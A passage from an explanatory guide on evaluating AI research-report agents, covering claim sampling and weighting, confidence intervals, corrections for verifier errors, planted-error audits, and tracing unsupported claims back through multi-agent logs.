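| 3, standard support | The report becomes somewhat weaker | 20% | 8 |
| 2, minor context | Little or none | 5% | 2 |
| 1, irrelevant | The report improves | 0% | 0 |

If a level has too few claims, its unfilled places go to the other levels. Within each level, claims that an AI verifier has flagged as doubtful have a higher chance of being selected.

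This method finds serious errors efficiently, but the share of errors in the sample is not the share in the report. Suppose a report has 200 claims and a verifier flags 40 of them. The evaluator checks 20 flagged claims and finds 10 unsupported, then checks 20 of the others and finds one. The sample's error rate is 11 out of 40, or 27.5%. But the flagged claims are only a fifth of the report, so each group has to count in proportion to its size:

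(40 × 10/20 + 160 × 1/20) ÷ 200 = 28 ÷ 200 = 14%

DeepFact found that 27% of the ordinary claims in its test set were unsupported. The researchers deliberately oversampled doubtful claims, so the rate in whole reports is probably lower.

### Comparing systems

A team comparing systems can use the same checks, but it has to treat every system alike:

1. Choose the questions, measures, minimum scores and main comparison before seeing any results.
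2. Give every system the same questions at about the same time. Save the reports, the research logs where available, and copies of the cited pages, which may change later.
3. Remove the systems' names and put the reports into one format, except when judging presentation.
4. Run the reference lookup and the support verifier on all the reports, and an outside search on a random sample of claims from each.
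5. Have people label a random sample of each system's claims, to find out how often the verifier is wrong about that system.
6. Score coverage against one list per question. Use an AI judge for reasoning only if it has caught planted flaws in similar reports, and have experts audit its reasons in disputed cases.
7. Compare the systems question by question, and publish each score with its uncertainty.

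### Why averages reward polish

An average lets strength in one quality make up for weakness in another. Here are the scores of two invented reports:

| | Presentation | Following instructions | Coverage | Support | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 95 | 90 | 85 | 55 | 81.25 |
| Report B | 65 | 80 | 75 | 95 | 78.75 |

Report A has the higher mean score, even though its sources support only 55% of its claims. It trails B by 40 points on support, but it leads by 30 on presentation, and its smaller leads on the other two scores total more than 10. If the evaluator requires a support score of at least 90, A fails and B passes.

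Developers can usually raise the average most easily by improving the presentation score, while raising the support score means changing how the agent reads, takes notes and cites.

An overall score can hide a complete failure on one part of a test. In Zhan and colleagues' stress test, 25 short questions had answers and 25 had none. Salesforce's agent correctly reported that 80% of the unanswerable questions had no answer, but it got none of the answerable ones right. Its overall accuracy of 40% was still the highest of the six agents, above that of OpenAI's agent, which scored 28% on each half. Zhan and colleagues also report their six measures of hallucination separately because the measures are too different to add up.

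Hirsch and colleagues found a similar problem with RACE, the whole-report score from DeepResearch Bench. TrajectoryKit, an open-source agent running on a small model, had a RACE score competitive with MS-Agent's, even though its citation recall was only 7.1%, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent.

Multiplying scores is a compromise between averaging them and setting a minimum. In LegalCiteTrust, Li and colleagues add a report's coverage score to its score for the amount of legal evidence, then multiply the sum by its citation trust score. For the invented reports, multiplying the support score by the average of the other three scores gives 49.5 for A and 69.7 for B.

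But multiplying the scores still lets more evidence make up for unreliable citations. When Li and colleagues let a model search court cases as well as laws, the model's trust score fell, but its final score rose from 0.97 to 1.03 because its reports contained more legal evidence.

### Whether minimum scores are arbitrary

Two objections to a minimum score of 90 are that quality doesn't jump at 90 and that a pass or fail verdict discards information. Reports scoring 89 and 91 get different verdicts though they are almost equally good, while reports scoring 91 and 99 get the same one.

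Averages also involve arbitrary choices, but these are harder to see. In the example above, each score counts for 25% of the mean. If support counted for 30% and the other three shared the rest equally, B would score higher, at 79.8 to 79.5. A minimum can at least be based on what the reader can tolerate. In a report with 200 claims, 90% support means 20 unsupported claims, which might be acceptable for background reading but not for a medical guideline.

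The evaluator can easily avoid losing information by publishing the scores alongside the verdict and using the other scores to rank the reports that pass. If harm rises steadily with each extra error, there is no natural place to set a minimum, so the evaluator can try several and report whether the top-ranked report changes.

Sampling error is a more serious problem. Even if all 40 claims in a sample are supported, the share of supported claims in the whole report could plausibly be as low as 91%. With one unsupported claim in the sample, it could be as low as 87%. So a sample of 40 can confirm that a report meets a 90% minimum only if every claim passes. Evaluators should therefore allow a third verdict, "undecided", and check more claims when the result matters.

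### How much a sample can show

Suppose that 4 claims in a random sample of 40 are unsupported. The measured rate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 23%. A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. This one is a Wilson interval:

interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured rate (0.10), *n* is the number of claims (40), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

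The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 1% to 19%. When the sample has no errors, it gives an interval of zero width, as if checking 40 claims could prove that the whole report had no errors. The Wilson interval for that case runs from 0% to 9%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of different sizes and found that even with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small samples.

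These formulas assume that each claim is an independent draw. If the aim is to estimate an agent's error rate in general, claims from the same report are not independent, because an agent that misreads one source may repeat the mistake in several places. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, gives the standard adjustment:

design effect = 1 + *ρ* × (*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of claims from each report, and *ρ* measures how alike claims from the same report are, with 0 meaning no more alike than claims from different reports. If the 40 claims come from four reports, ten from each, and *ρ* is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 40 claims then give about as much information as 14 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 2% to 35%. Taking one claim from each of 40 reports would avoid this, as would sampling at random from the whole of a single report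 and drawing conclusions only about that report.

The adjustment can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, reanalyzed a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error, which is used to calculate the interval.

Teams comparing systems should treat each question as one unit and calculate the difference between the systems' scores on it. Hard questions tend to lower every system's score, so taking the difference cancels much of the variation. In an example of Miller's, where two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

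Huang and colleagues did something similar for DeepFact-Eval. They repeatedly drew 15 reports at random from their 15 test reports, allowing repeats, and recalculated DeepFact-Eval's lead over GPT-Researcher each time. The lead was about 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 23. Even this interval may be a little too narrow, since *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that such methods need about 50 groups.

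Comparing many systems can also produce false positives. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still differ significantly at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that corrects for multiple comparisons and resamples whole groups of related results.

### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

A larger sample doesn't remove errors made by the verifier. Suppose it flags 20% of claims as unsupported. Its detection rate, the share of unsupported claims that it flags, is 80%, and its false-alarm rate, the share of supported claims that it flags, is 10%. The flags are a mixture of the two groups:

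flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) ≈ 14%

The uncorrected 20% was too high because false alarms outnumbered missed errors. This verifier's flagged rate is too high when fewer than a third of the claims are unsupported, and too low when more than a third are.

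*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, and shows how to calculate an interval for the result. The interval has to be wider than usual because the detection and false-alarm rates are also estimates. Suppose the verifier checked 1,000 claims, and people measured its two rates on 50 unsupported and 100 supported claims. The paper's method then gives an interval of about 5% to 22% for the true rate of unsupported claims. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so labelling more supported claims would narrow the interval more than running the verifier on another 1,000 claims.

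The correction can also make a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* against measuring a verifier's error rates on one system and applying them to another. Suppose 10% of system X's claims and 14% of system Y's are unsupported. The verifier has a false-alarm rate of 10% for both, but it detects 80% of X's unsupported claims and only 50% of Y's, perhaps because Y's errors are subtler. It therefore flags 17.0% of X's claims and 15.6% of Y's. Correcting both figures with the error rates measured on X gives 10% for X and 8% for Y, so Y wrongly appears to be the better system.

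Fiedler found a reversal like this with real data when AI judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. The correction is also unstable, and the verifier needs replacing, when the detection rate is barely higher than the false-alarm rate, because the correction then divides by a number close to zero.

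### Testing the whole procedure

An evaluator can test the complete procedure by planting errors in reports that someone has already checked. Each copy should contain one error, such as:

- an invented reference
- a swapped pair of sources
- an outdated figure with a source that agrees with it
- a missing study that would change the conclusion
- a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence.

The auditors shouldn't know which copies contain errors. They should run every step, including the sampling, because they can miss an error by never checking the claim that contains it. If they check a random 40 of 200 claims and catch 80% of the false ones they check, their chance of catching a particular false claim is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. If they always check the central claims, their chance of catching a false one among them is 80%.

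The planted errors should resemble real ones. Huang and colleagues based theirs on mistakes they had seen agents make in collecting evidence, analyzing it or generalizing from it. In one sentence, they changed the proportion of soil bacteria carrying a resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300.

The test also needs unaltered reports to measure false alarms. One set that Zhang and colleagues describe can't be used for this because it contains 6,350 wrong citations and no correct ones. They also describe a test of a tool called CiteAudit. In an AI-generated collection, 95% of the references the tool flagged were faulty. In a collection of real-world references, only 75% were, though the tool caught about as many of the faulty ones.

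A small test can only rule out a poor procedure. An audit that catches all 20 planted errors could still plausibly miss up to 16% of similar ones.

### Tracing an error to the step that caused it

Knowing that a report contains an unsupported claim doesn't tell its developer what to fix. With the agent's research log, an evaluator can usually find out by asking:

1. Did the agent retrieve a source that supports the claim? If so, it probably attached the wrong citation.
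2. If not, does the claim appear in the agent's notes? If so, the error arose in reading or note-taking. Otherwise, it arose in writing.
3. For a missing fact, did the agent retrieve it? If so, the agent dropped it later. Otherwise, the search or the plan was at fault.

Hirsch and colleagues automated this kind of tracing for systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. Their program takes an unsupported sentence in the final report and compares it with everything the last agent received. It gives one of four verdicts:

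| Verdict | What the program finds |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence |
| Reliance on uncited input | The support came partly from notes without a source |
| Uncited output | The agent had cited support but gave no citation |
| Insufficient citations | The agent left out some of the sources it needed |

If the last agent passed on its input correctly, the program tests the agent before it, working backward until it finds the error or reaches the original source. People classified 50 sentences and agreed with the program's verdict on 76% of them.

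In each of the three systems tested, most of the errors began with the coordinating agent, which assembles the final report, but the kinds of error differed:

| System | Errors that began with the coordinating agent | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 100% | 95% |

TrajectoryKit's coordinating agent often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Most of MS-Agent's errors were faulty citations, some of which pointed to the system's internal notes instead of documents.

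The coordinating agent didn't always have the highest error rate. In AI-Q, it made mistakes in 31% of the sentences sampled from its output, compared with 71% for the agents that wrote research notes. Many of those mistakes may never have reached the report. The method also works backward and stops at the first error it finds, so it can attribute a problem to the last agent when it started with an earlier one. For example, if one agent writes a note without a citation and the coordinating agent uses it, the method attributes the error to the coordinating agent.

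Agents that summarized one document at a time made few mistakes. In MS-Agent, fewer than 1% of the sampled sentences from such summaries were wrong. But when an agent in AI-Q summarized all the results of a search together, 62% of the sampled sentences were wrong.

Based on these findings, the researchers tried two changes to AI-Q. One gave the coordinating agent extracts from the sources instead of the research notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%, though with only 50 questions, that gain could be partly luck. As in Wu's experiment with CLAIMWRITER, the overall quality score barely changed. It stayed between 52 and 53 on RACE.

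Zhan and colleagues audited the whole log, including the plan and the searches, and found that the balance between wrong citations and unsupported claims varied widely between agents. For OpenAI's agent, 7% of claims had the wrong citation and 15% had no support anywhere. For Salesforce's, the figures were 21% and 11%. Better matching of claims to sources could therefore fix about a third of these errors in OpenAI's agent and most of them in Salesforce's.

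They also traced errors that led to other errors. In the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the log, which suggests checking early notes before the agent builds on them. But only 0.2% to 1.8% of the agents' planned steps were based on an earlier false claim.

Commercial products may not show everything they do. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct the logs from what the products displayed, and Grok didn't show its planning. Without a log, an evaluator can still check whether another source in the report supports the claim, but can't tell whether the agent failed to find a fact or found it and left it out.

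### Which checks catch which errors

| Error | Checks that catch it | Checks that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Database and archive lookup, with manual review | Counting citations; most rubrics |
| Real reference with wrong details | Comparing each field with the publisher's record | Testing whether the link works |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | Reading the relevant part of the source | Link tests; checks of the title or topic |
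| False claim that its source supports | Outside search; rubric criteria that state the correct fact | Citation checks |
| Outdated claim | Outside search with a fixed date; an up-to-date register | Citation checks; criteria that accept old answers |
| Claim with no citation | Citation recall over all claims; outside search | Citation precision; recall over cited claims only |
| Missing study or fact | Comparison with an expert's list or a list of required facts | Any check that starts from the report's own sentences |
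| Ignored instruction | A checklist of the user's conditions | Citation and fact checks |
| Conclusion that doesn't follow | Writing out the evidence and the connecting assumption | Citation, fact and coverage checks |
| One-sided or overconfident conclusion | Asking the question with the opposite slant; comparing the wording with the evidence | Scores for tone alone; citation checks |
| False claim that an idea is new | A search that also finds the known key works | A search that finds nothing and hasn't been tested |
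| Padding with repetition | Reading the whole report; comparing reports at equal length | Coverage scores; relevance scores; many AI judges |
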